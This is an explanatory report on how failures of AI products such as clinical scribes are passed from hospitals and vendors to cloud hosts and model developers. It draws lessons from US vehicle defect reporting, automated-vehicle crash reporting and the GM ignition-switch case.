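# How AI deployers report failures back to model developers

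## Who sees an AI product fail, and who can fix it

Most organisations that use AI did not train the underlying model. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Other companies build products on those models and sell them to hospitals, banks and schools. When a product fails, there are often several contracts between the people who notice and the people who can change the model. Failure reporting means getting an account of the failure to the people who can change the model. Aviation and the car industry have had reporting systems for decades, but those for AI are new and patchy.

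In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The hospital is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The software vendor that supplies the scribe is a *downstream provider*, a company that builds a product on another company's model and sells it to deployers. The vendor wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request. It rents the model from a cloud host, which runs it in its own data centres. The *model developer* trained the model and can change it. The EU legal term for the developer is "provider of a general-purpose AI model".

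One Monday the host moves the vendor's account to a newer version of the model. Neither the hospital nor the vendor changes anything. The notes get a little shorter and, if anything, read better. But the new version sometimes leaves the allergy line blank when a patient mentions an allergy in passing, such as while explaining why an old antibiotic did not agree with her. The doctor still has eleven patients to see and signs the note. Nine days later a ward pharmacist happens to ask the patient about penicillin and stops the prescription. That same week a man in another department gets the drug and breaks out in hives.

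The pharmacist's catch is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The man's reaction is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction contributed to harm. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare definitions and find that the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave near misses out of theirs. They also find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though other high-risk industries collect them routinely. If the pharmacist writes down what happened and the hospital sends it to the vendor, that account is a *field report*. The term comes from the car industry, where it means a written account of a product's failure in use that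 staff, a dealer or a fleet operator sends to the manufacturer.

Each step of the story has a real counterpart. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other companies, offers a setting that automatically switches a customer's deployment to the new default version after at least two weeks' notice. Microsoft sends the notice to its customer, here the vendor, and the hospital may never hear of it. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported on a Microsoft service that updates a whole pool of models while the address stays the same, and quoted the engineer Christos Panagiotidis: "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." Changing the model is enough to change the notes. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that different models produced different notes from the same prompt.

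*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test on simulated medication histories in which an AI scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, including a prawn allergy that it entered as "nil known". In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found wrong drug names and diagnoses in National Health Service records. Stanciuc counts 27 such tools in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

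### What each party can see and change

The table gives a typical arrangement for the hospital's tool. Contracts can shift almost any cell.

| | Hospital (deployer) | Software vendor (downstream provider) | Cloud host | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Usually, within its contract | Pass through its machines; staff may read some | Often not |
| System prompt | Rarely | Writes it | Arrives with each request | Often not |
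| Later harm | Yes, if someone makes the link | Only if told | Only if told | Only if told |
| Other customers' cases | No | Its own customers' | Traffic and error rates across customers | Whatever customers and hosts pass on |
| Can change | Its own checks; whether to use the tool | Prompt, output checks, choice of model | Version on offer, hardware, settings | The model itself |

Model developers see almost nothing of these failures directly, partly by design. Microsoft promises customers who use OpenAI's models on its cloud that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. AWS's *Data retention* makes a similar promise for Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. For Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic does not get them. Hospitals have good reasons to want such terms, but the terms also prevent a developer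 from examining the prompts and outputs behind a failure.

These terms can change within months. When Amazon launched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers who used the model to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* called this a broken promise to customers. By November the sharing had stopped. On Microsoft's platform, however, Anthropic runs the Claude models on infrastructure it manages and processes the prompts, according to Microsoft. The developer's view of the hospital's blank allergy lines would therefore depend on which platform the vendor used.

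Hosts that review content mostly look for abuse. Microsoft's reviewers read samples that its systems have flagged as possible misuse, and these are unlikely to include a tidy clinical note with one line missing. Holding the data doesn't guarantee that engineers can read it. Anthropic's privacy controls limited when its engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those users had not sent in as feedback, according to the company's account of a run of faults in 2025, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*.

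The hospital sees more of the harm than anyone else, but not all at once. Klang (2026) points out that staff and software copy, summarise and code a clinical note after the doctor has signed it, so a small error can compound through the patient's record. The person who finally notices the error may work in another department and may not know that an AI scribe wrote the original note.

The parties less likely to see the failure have more power to fix it. The hospital can switch the tool off or tell its doctors to check the allergy line. The vendor can rewrite its prompt, or return to the older version of the model for as long as the host keeps it running. That fixes the vendor's own product, but if the vendor tells nobody, another company that uses the same model to write discharge letters will keep leaving out allergies. Only the developer, the party least likely to know about the failure,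 can correct the model for both companies.

### Why tests and monitors let the failure through

The vendor could have tested the new version during the two weeks' notice. Suppose the fault affects one consultation in 200, and the vendor replays 100 recorded consultations. The chance that none shows the fault is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. At that rate, a hospital group with 1,000 consultations a day would see about five blank allergy lines daily. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that omissions are the most common error of these tools, so a single blank line in a test might not alarm anyone.

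The developer's tests resemble the ward even less, because they do not include the vendor's prompt or patients who mention penicillin halfway through a story about a holiday. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model may know too little about it to find the risks they add, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. Their paper does not cover firms that use a model as it is, but the difficulty seems much the same when a vendor only writes a prompt.

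Even a company that makes both the model and the product can miss failures that its users notice. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes in the product; the underlying model service was unaffected. One change contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, showed no ill effect in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests run after the complaints showed a 3% drop on one measure. At first neither staff use nor the company's evaluations reproduced what users described. Anthropic says users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples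 made the repairs possible. Those users could reach the model's developer directly, whereas the hospital's report has to pass through two more companies.

Automatic monitoring can miss failures because monitors for cloud software track things that are easy to count, such as failed calls and response times. One monitor at Microsoft raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. If the scribe leaves an allergy out of a note, the call still succeeds, and the model responds promptly, in good English and under the right headings. To catch the error, a monitor would have to compare the note with what the patient said.

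The best study of who notices AI product failures is *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025). Using Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, they compared closed incidents that belonged to generative-AI services or had a word such as "GPT" in the title with an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. The researchers attribute the difference to Microsoft having adapted many of its monitors from ordinary cloud services, and to the AI services having less variety of monitors, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, against 74 elsewhere. Methods for detecting invalid output automatically existed, but the researchers judged none of them both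 cheap and fully effective.

The 38.3% figure covers incidents found by people, including Microsoft's own engineers, so it is not the share that customers found. "Incident" here means any service fault with a ticket, whether or not it harmed anyone. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, where thin monitoring is to be expected. The data come from one company and stop almost three years ago. In a smaller set of severe incidents that the team sorted by hand, about half were slow or failing services, and only 14.5% were invalid outputs, the group that would include a missing allergy.

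For that group, the reliance on people is probably heavier than the headline number suggests. Chen and colleagues note that users often report invalid outputs, and an error that nobody questions never enters the records. Microsoft also took longer to resolve reports from people and reassigned 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of monitors' alerts. A monitor's alert identifies the failing service and often links to a repair guide. A user's report that "the notes have got worse" does neither, so the content of a field report matters.

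### Three kinds of report

The pharmacist's story could go to three different places. One route runs from the hospital to the vendor and then to the developer, so that someone can repair the model. This route concerns deployers most directly, but not every developer has a channel for it, according to Wei and Heim.

Developers also report to governments. The EU, California and others have passed laws requiring them to report certain grave events, which each law defines differently. These reports are meant for oversight, and the threshold is high enough that the pharmacist's near miss would not count as a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act.

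Finally, anyone can report a failure to a public database, and some databases also collect cases from the press. The OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026) is one case collected this way. It describes clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in California who complained that their AI scribe produced inaccurate notes. Such databases make failures visible, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information needed to learn from a case. They also receive few reports from the companies involved. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. A developer that relies on these databases to learn of failures will mostly get news stories,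 without the transcript or the prompt.

### A model as a car part

A model sold to many vendors is like a car part sold to many manufacturers. If a supplier's airbag has a fault, each carmaker sees a few odd failures in its own cars and can think of local reasons for them. The common cause becomes clear only when someone compares the reports, so American law requires carmakers to regularly send the safety regulator data that may reveal a defect, which is known as early-warning reporting. Similarly, a model that tends to drop facts people mention in passing might leave out an allergy at a hospital, an earlier claim at an insurer and a deadline at a law firm, and none of the three would recognise that the others had the same problem.

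Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2025. Three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models overlapped, and one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, InfoQ (2025) reported. The symptoms differed between hosting platforms, and the reports did not indicate a single cause.

The comparison with a faulty airbag is weak in at least three ways. A host can move all its customers to a corrected version remotely, which makes repair far easier than a recall. But the faulty version reached them just as easily. And once the host has retired a version, the vendor can no longer run it there to reproduce the failure, whereas a laboratory can keep a broken airbag for years.

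Outputs also vary from run to run. If the scribe processes the same consultation twice, the allergy may appear in one note and not in the other. A single failure report or a single clean re-run is therefore weak evidence about whether there is a defect. Stronger evidence comes from the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of consultations, and the hospital or the vendor has to supply both numbers.

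The hardest difference is that a general model's uses are open-ended, while an airbag has one job and a specification that an engineer can measure it against. The developer sold a general model and the vendor decided to use it to write clinical notes, so the two can disagree in good faith about whether a blank allergy line is a fault in the model or a gap in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that symptoms seldom identify the cause, because faulty hardware, wrong settings, bugs and misuse can all produce the same strange output. The vendor and the developer would have to start from the hospital's examples and work out which layer had changed.

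## How the American early-warning and recall system for cars works

In August 2000 the tyre maker Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. The tread could peel off at speed, and the vehicle sometimes rolled over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, eventually linked 271 deaths to the tyres. Before the recall, several organisations each held part of the evidence. In 1998 the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 tread failures, but NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000. Ford had been replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia since 1999, and no American law required it to tell NHTSA. Firestone had its own file of injury and damage claims.

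Congress responded with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on 1 November 2000. The Act required NHTSA to write rules for early-warning reporting, which NHTSA issued in July 2002. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA within five working days if they run a safety campaign abroad for a product substantially similar to one they sell in the United States. This requirement would have alerted NHTSA to the Saudi tyres.

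NHTSA needs this information because it does not approve new cars. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards (Canis 2021, *Motor Vehicle Safety*). NHTSA buys and tests a sample of new models, but otherwise it learns about defects from cars already on the road.

### What a manufacturer receives and what it must send

A large carmaker learns of failures from owners' complaints, dealers' bills for warranty repairs, its own engineers' inspections of damaged cars, and claims from lawyers and insurers. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, treats an engineer's inspection as direct evidence from someone with technical training. It considers owners' complaints weaker evidence because owners usually know little about the systems in their cars. Warranty claims are numerous enough for statistical analysis.

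The full duty to report applies to companies that make or import at least 5,000 cars a year, with lower thresholds for buses and emergency vehicles. The table shows what they send NHTSA every quarter, according to NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023).

| What the manufacturer holds | What NHTSA gets |
|---|---|
| Production figures | Number of vehicles, by model and model year |
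| Claims and notices of death or injury | One record per event, with the vehicle's identification number, the date, the place, the number of people hurt and the part blamed |
| Claims for property damage | A count for each part of the vehicle |
| Owners' complaints | A count for each part |
| Warranty claims paid | A count for each part |
| Field reports | A count for each part, and copies of most reports that did not come from dealers |

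The death and injury records and the copied field reports are *incident-level data*, with one record per event, while the counts are *aggregate data*. For cars, manufacturers sort the counts under 25 headings, such as steering, airbags and electrical system, and cover the current model year and the nine before it. If a carmaker reports 14 complaints about one model's electrical system, NHTSA cannot tell from that number whether radios went dead or engines cut out on the motorway.

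The reports also arrive late. For April to June 2026, NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* lists due dates of 2 September for the counts and 16 September for copies of field reports. A manufacturer that received a field report on 1 April could therefore send it 168 days later and still meet the deadline.

Each month, manufacturers also send NHTSA copies of every defect notice they issue to more than one dealer or owner, even if the defect is unrelated to safety. NHTSA receives about 17,600 of these a year, according to its *Reporting of Information and Documents about Potential Defects* (2025). The rule dates from 2002, before carmakers could change a car's software remotely. Some now report remote updates that fix bugs, but NHTSA found in its 2023 review that companies interpret the duty differently. A regulator that wanted to know when an AI model had changed would have to decide early which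 updates count as changes.

### Fleet operators and parts makers

Two details of these rules matter a good deal for AI. First, a field report can come from any organisation that the manufacturer knows to own or operate a fleet, as well as from staff and dealers. Second, the report counts "regardless of whether verified or assessed to be lacking in merit", so the manufacturer can't drop it because its engineers disagree with it.

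If the owner of one car writes to the manufacturer that the brakes failed, the manufacturer adds the letter to a count of complaints. If a taxi company writes the same letter, it is a field report, and the manufacturer must normally send NHTSA a copy. This requirement covers field reports about the listed parts, a fire or a rollover, but not product evaluation reports. The law doesn't require the taxi company to write, and the manufacturer's duty begins only when it receives the letter.

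A hospital group that uses an AI scribe in thousands of consultations is more like a fleet operator than a private driver. It sees the same product fail repeatedly and has staff who can write down what happened. Under a rule of this kind, the pharmacist's account of the missing penicillin allergy would reach a regulator in her own words, provided the hospital sent it to the software vendor.

Companies that make original parts for new cars, such as airbags or ignition switches, do not send quarterly reports. The only early-warning data they have to report are claims and notices of death that allege a defect in their product, while makers of tyres and child seats have much fuller duties. Yet a supplier of original parts may be the only company that could connect failures in cars from several carmakers.

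If the same rules applied to AI, the scribe's vendor would report the near miss and the man's hives to the regulator, and the model developer, as the equivalent of a parts maker, would report neither. Parts makers, like carmakers, must still notify NHTSA if they find a safety defect in their own product, but the rules leave a gap in the routine data that might lead them, or NHTSA, to look for one.

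### How NHTSA sorts the reports

NHTSA also takes complaints directly from the public. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how the agency's Office of Defects Investigation handles these complaints and the information manufacturers send. In 2019 the office received 75,267 complaints, and 32,482 of them needed a closer look. Manufacturers sent more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins that year.

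Staff first remove anything that isn't about a safety defect in a vehicle, such as complaints about upholstery or bad road surfaces. Each investigative division covers particular manufacturers and reads the complaints about them daily. A separate division looks for unusual trends in the early-warning data. If a problem seems worth pursuing, an investigator gathers related cases and searches other sources, such as insurers' records or car auction websites.

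NHTSA follows up on some of the deaths and injuries in the quarterly record by asking the manufacturer for the claim, the police report and any data the car recorded during the crash. For reports covering 2021, it asked about every fatal incident but only 18% of the injuries.

The investigator then places the problem on a *risk matrix*, a grid that combines the severity of a failure with its frequency. NHTSA publishes a generic version marked G, Y and R, presumably for green, yellow and red.

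| Would the driver notice in time? | Likely harm | Frequency 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not | Severe or fatal injury | Y | R | R | R | R |
| Probably not | Moderate injury | G | Y | R | R | R |
| Probably | Severe or fatal injury | G | G | Y | R | R |
| Probably | Moderate injury | G | G | G | Y | R |
| Not considered | Minor injury | G | G | G | G | Y |

The generic matrix gives no numbers for its five frequency levels. NHTSA defines the levels separately in each matrix it uses for a particular hazard, such as loss of steering. In an invented example, level 2 might run from 0.3 to 1 failure per 10,000 vehicles, and level 4 from 2 to 5.

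Two models of car sometimes lose their power steering without warning, and the likely result is a moderate injury. Model A has 12 reports from 40,000 cars, or 3 per 10,000, which puts it at level 4. Model B has 30 reports from 600,000 cars, or 0.5 per 10,000, which puts it at level 2. On the second row of the matrix, Model A is rated red and Model B yellow. Model B has more than twice as many reports, but Model A's report rate is six times as high. If a warning light came on before the steering failed, both cars would move down two rows, Model A to yellow and Model B to green.

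Investigators use the matrix to set priorities and help decide whether to open an investigation. It depends on production figures because a count of failures means little without the *exposure*, the amount of use by which the count is divided to give a rate. Exposure is hard to measure even for cars. NHTSA reports that model names in the production data don't always match those in the complaints and field reports, which makes some rates hard to calculate. The number of vehicles is also only a rough measure of use, since a taxi counts the same as a car that is rarely driven.

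No regulator receives quarterly counts of consultations that use AI scribes. Severity is easier to apply. A note with a blank allergy line looks normal, so the doctor would probably not notice the omission in time, and an allergic reaction to penicillin can kill. That puts the failure on the top row, where even the lowest frequency scores yellow.

### From an investigation to a recall

A formal investigation usually begins with a *preliminary evaluation*. NHTSA sends the manufacturer a letter asking for technical documents and every related complaint, claim and incident. If the answers don't resolve the matter, NHTSA moves to an *engineering analysis*, in which it may test vehicles and send similar letters to other manufacturers. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny the petition.

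If NHTSA finds enough evidence of a safety defect and the manufacturer still hasn't acted, the agency can send a letter requesting a recall. It can then formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, which the Department of Justice can enforce in court. NHTSA rarely has to go that far. In 2019 manufacturers carried out 966 recalls, while NHTSA opened only 37 new investigations. NHTSA attributes this to its regular meetings with manufacturers to review the data, after which they often decide on a recall themselves.

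Formal investigations can be very slow, with delays that more reports would not have done much to shorten. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis within a year. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (Pouliott, 2023), an audit by the transport department's Inspector General, examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets. The preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average. In a smaller sample from 2021, seven of eight were late. The priority score was missing from 41% of the office's records of potential defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks. Staff numbers rose from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet the number of new investigations hardly changed.

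A manufacturer must file a defect notice within five working days after it knew, or should have known, that one of its products has a safety defect. The law counts a defect as a matter of safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. The notice has to cover

- how and when the manufacturer identified the defect;
- which vehicles or parts it affects;
- what the danger is;
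- how the manufacturer plans to remedy it.

A recall typically starts with this notice. The manufacturer then has 60 days to write to the owners, in an envelope marked "important safety recall", and must offer a free repair or other remedy. If the repair parts aren't ready, it must still send a letter about the danger, then a second letter when they are. Because many owners ignore the letter, the manufacturer also reports to NHTSA for at least six quarters on how many vehicles it has repaired.

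How strict the five-day limit is depends on when the five days start. A company can spend months deciding whether a problem is a defect, and NHTSA can usually determine only afterwards, from the company's own records, whether the company should have known sooner. Manufacturers must keep the records behind their early-warning reports for five years.

### What NHTSA learned from twenty years of reports

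In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to study how useful the early-warning data were, and NHTSA published its review in May 2023. The agency had learned more from individual cases than from totals. It found the most effective material to be copies of non-dealer field reports, claims of death, injury and property damage, foreign recalls, and manufacturers' notices to dealers and owners. The least effective was the counts of consumer complaints and field reports, which NHTSA also considered a heavy burden to produce.

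The totals have flaws that could explain why they disappoint. Some categories are so broad that a dangerous fault is hard to spot among trivial ones, and a 2015 Inspector General's audit found that manufacturers classified similar problems inconsistently, the National Law Review reported. Also, when a carmaker invites owners to bring in their cars for a precautionary repair, each repair counts as a warranty claim. The total jumps and often triggers NHTSA's statistical alarm, even though the jump shows that owners are getting the repair.

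The review listed 24 proposed changes. The main ones were as follows.

- Manufacturers would send individual records of dealers' field reports and property-damage claims. Warranty claims would be the only category left as counts.
- They would send field reports and claims monthly, in a standard electronic format.
- Each record would carry the vehicle identification number. At present the make, model and model year are enough.
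- Reports would cover vehicles up to 15 years old, up from 10, since recalls increasingly involve older cars.
- Every two months, certain manufacturers would list the possible safety problems that they were examining internally.

The last proposal would have expanded reporting the most, because the existing rules don't cover a company's own investigations. NHTSA calculated that without such a list, its analysis of incidents other than claims of death, injury and damage would still use less than 10% of the data available to manufacturers.

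The carmakers objected to most of this. In a letter to NHTSA, Auto Innovators (2024) argued that more data can make a defect harder to find, because useful reports get lost among useless ones. The original rules required companies to submit reports as they first came in. The association wrote that having to keep updating them would take engineers away from investigations the companies thought worthwhile. It also complained that the review contained no quantitative analysis of costs and benefits. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the ranking of the data. NHTSA described its experience and gave its reasons, but did not say how many defects each type of report had revealed first.

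Auto Innovators objected most to the list of internal investigations. NHTSA had considered a similar requirement in 2001 but dropped it after manufacturers pointed out that it is hard to say when an investigation has begun and warned that having to report investigations might discourage them from starting any. It has since required such lists from Hyundai, Kia and Daimler Trucks, but only in settlements over alleged violations, with terms specific to each company. The start of an investigation is hard to define because an engineer may dismiss a suspected danger in an afternoon, and a minor quality complaint may turn out months later to be a safety defect. AI developers could raise the same objection, so a rule for them would need a clear trigger, such as the opening of a ticket with a given severity.

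NHTSA and Auto Innovators agreed on more than the tone of the letter suggests. Auto Innovators did not defend the counts of consumer complaints, but said that dropping them would save most companies little because software they built years ago already produces the numbers. That contradicts NHTSA's view that the counts are a heavy burden. The companies are in a better position to know, but they also have an interest in making the reform's savings look small and its costs look large. NHTSA estimates that labour for the current reports costs the whole industry about $2.8 million a year. Auto Innovators thought the annual effect of the proposals would probably exceed $100 million.

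NHTSA said in 2023 that it expected to propose new rules, but it does not appear to have done so by December 2026. In February 2025 it asked to extend the existing data collection "without change", and its list of duties for 2026 still includes the quarterly counts of complaints and field reports. NHTSA finalized the last major revision of the categories in 2013, following its *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting* (2012). Since then, there has been little support for new burdens on carmakers. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes how NHTSA eased the rules on seat-belt reminders after requests from the industry.

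A regulator for AI could apply the finding without waiting for the reform. If it can ask for only one thing, it should probably ask for individual failure reports that are detailed enough to identify the product, because it can calculate totals from them later, but nobody can recover individual cases from a total.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

Early-warning reports are a poor fit for self-driving cars because they don't show whether a vehicle had an automated system, include a crash only if someone has alleged a defect, and arrive months later. In 2021 NHTSA used a different power to issue the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report individual crashes. NHTSA says that before the order, timely crash notifications were limited and varied by manufacturer.

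The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* is meant to do all the driving once mature. A *Level 2 driver-assistance system* can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver has to stay fully engaged. The company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if nobody alleges a defect.

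The duty applies to carmakers and developers of driving systems. For automated driving, it also applies to companies that operate the vehicles, but not to individual owners or drivers. The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. This is a closer model for AI than the early-warning rules, because the software's developer and the company that put the software in a car share the duty to ensure crashes are reported.

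An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 gave companies more time and narrowed what they report.

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| A pedestrian or other vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved in the crash, with an update within 10 days | 5 days if the vehicle struck them |
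| An airbag goes off | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no longer a trigger for Level 2 |
| Other crashes with automated driving | Monthly, for all of them | Monthly, for crashes with property damage that meet further conditions |
| No crashes that month | A report saying so | Nothing |

A crash meets the further conditions in the fifth row if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking.

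NHTSA had found that the one-day limit was of little benefit to it. Companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, but the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted it directly after a serious crash. The new five-day limit seems a reasonable trade-off if they keep doing so, though the order does not require it. NHTSA expects the new version of the order to take companies about 19,200 hours a year, down from about 31,300.

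NHTSA once planned to propose a rule that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. At the time, the order was due to expire in April 2026. In March 2026 the agency asked for comments on extending the data collection for three years. It received 14, most of which supported the extension but suggested changes. The agency decided to keep the order unchanged, and in May NHTSA (2026) opened a second round of comments, which ran until 25 June.

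The order has produced thousands of individual crash reports, but it is hard to work out a safety record from them. Under the earlier versions, the developer of a driving system, the carmaker and the operator might all report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates rarely helped an investigation and sometimes made one crash look like two. Since June 2025 one report is enough, unless another company knows something materially different. Each company is still responsible for making sure that somebody has reported the crash. The change should make the counts more accurate, but a company now has to know what the others have reported before it can tell whether it has anything to add. In the case of the AI scribe, the hospital would know about the patient's reaction and the host would know which version of the model was running, so a rule that accepted one report might miss one of these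 facts.

A more serious flaw is that the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove with the system on. Suppose one company's vehicles have 200 crashes in 50 million miles and another's have 40 in 5 million. The second company's crash rate is twice as high, at 8 per million miles rather than 4, but the crash reports alone make the first look five times worse. The early-warning rules at least require production figures.

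Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes, and the deadline runs from the day a company receives notice. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will hear about crashes that another learns of only if a customer complains. The company with better monitoring will report more crashes, even if its cars are just as safe.

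## Why GM's ignition switches and Takata's airbags were recalled so late

General Motors (GM) began selling cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2002 and did not recall any of them for the fault until February 2014. The Japanese supplier Takata gave carmakers false test data about its airbags from 2000 to 2015, even after some had killed people. Early-warning reporting began in 2003 but did not lead to an early recall in either case. Prosecutors, auditors and Congress later obtained many of the internal records, so it is possible to trace who knew what and where the information stopped.

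### How GM came to treat the fault as an inconvenience

An ignition switch must hold the key in the "run" position while the car is moving. In March 2001 GM specified that turning the key out of "run" must take a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres. An early version of the switch repeatedly failed the supplier's tests, and the GM engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell". A stronger switch might have caused electrical problems or delayed production, so he told the supplier to carry on with the existing one. The first car with the switch, the Saturn Ion, went on sale in 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt followed in 2004. GM later admitted this and much of what followed in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

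The switch was so weak that a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key to "accessory" or "off" at speed. The engine cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that fires the airbags also lost power, so the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

GM heard about the stalls almost immediately from customers, its own test drivers and journalists. In June 2005 two of its safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch it off. GM told the press it did not consider this a safety problem. The engineers who made that judgement did not realise that the airbags depended on the same switch, although other GM employees had understood this by 2001.

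GM had a committee that should have caught the ignition switch problem. Its members came from across the vehicle's systems so that somebody would recognise when a fault in one system affected another, but none of them did in this case. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate the delay, describes the committee in his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014).

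The judgement mattered because a manufacturer has to recall a car with a safety defect whatever the repair costs, but it can take cost into account when a problem only annoys customers. In March 2005 GM closed the first of six engineering inquiries because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". One rejected fix, a different key head, would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers weighed cost this way because they failed to see that they were dealing with a safety defect (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told employees that investigators had "misdiagnosed" a defect as a matter of customer satisfaction, according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*.

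One manager working on the Cobalt did object. He knew nothing about the airbags, but he thought suddenly losing power steering and brakes was dangerous enough to justify a repair at any cost. In March 2010, GM recalled the Cobalt for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that loss of power steering was a safety defect in itself, but nobody applied the same reasoning to the switch.

GM also made the fault harder for others to find. In February 2005 it sent dealers a note about engine "stalls" caused by the key. Later that year it replaced the note with a formal bulletin that didn't use the word. A senior manager had ordered it left out because he knew that NHTSA was sensitive to stalling and did not want to attract its attention. As a result, a dealer's mechanic who searched for the word that customers used would not find the bulletin either. The bulletin offered a small insert that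 made the key less likely to turn, but by 2014 only about 430 customers had received one.

### The redesign that hid the cause

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one, with a longer plunger inside. GM normally gave a changed part a new number, but he directed that this one keep the old number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. GM put the stronger switch in new cars but did nothing about the cars it had already sold.

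GM's files did record the change. A March 2007 note from an inquiry into another problem with the Ion mentioned it. An internal chronology that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published lists the new plunger and spring under 26 April 2006, with the remark "No P/N change". But because the part number stayed the same, an investigator who looked it up would have found no sign of a second design.

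This misled GM's investigators. In 2007 an airbag engineer who worked with GM's lawyers began tracking Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed. He noticed that the failures seemed to stop after model year 2007. Crash recorders often showed the key in "accessory" or "off", which pointed to the switch. But the part number implied that the 2008 cars had the same switch as the 2005 cars, and a bad switch should have caused failures in both. So the investigators considered other explanations, including an electrical fault that made the recorder register the wrong key position.

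They also asked the switch engineer, who in 2009 denied making any relevant change, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). He denied it again in 2012 and has since said he does not remember authorising the redesign.

The family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia sued GM, and their investigator took two switches apart, compared them and found that the design had changed. In April 2013 the family's lawyer showed the switch engineer X-ray photographs of a short plunger and a long one. In *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, the chairman pointed out that GM had not made this comparison in more than seven years of investigations. The supplier confirmed the redesign in writing in October 2013.

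The unchanged part number is the best-known detail of the case. According to Automotive News Europe (2014), Valukas thought it "highly likely" that GM would have finished its investigation much faster if others had known of the redesign. That is plausible for 2009 to 2013, but it doesn't explain the earlier delay, when GM was treating the stalls as a nuisance and nobody was looking for the cause of the airbag failures.

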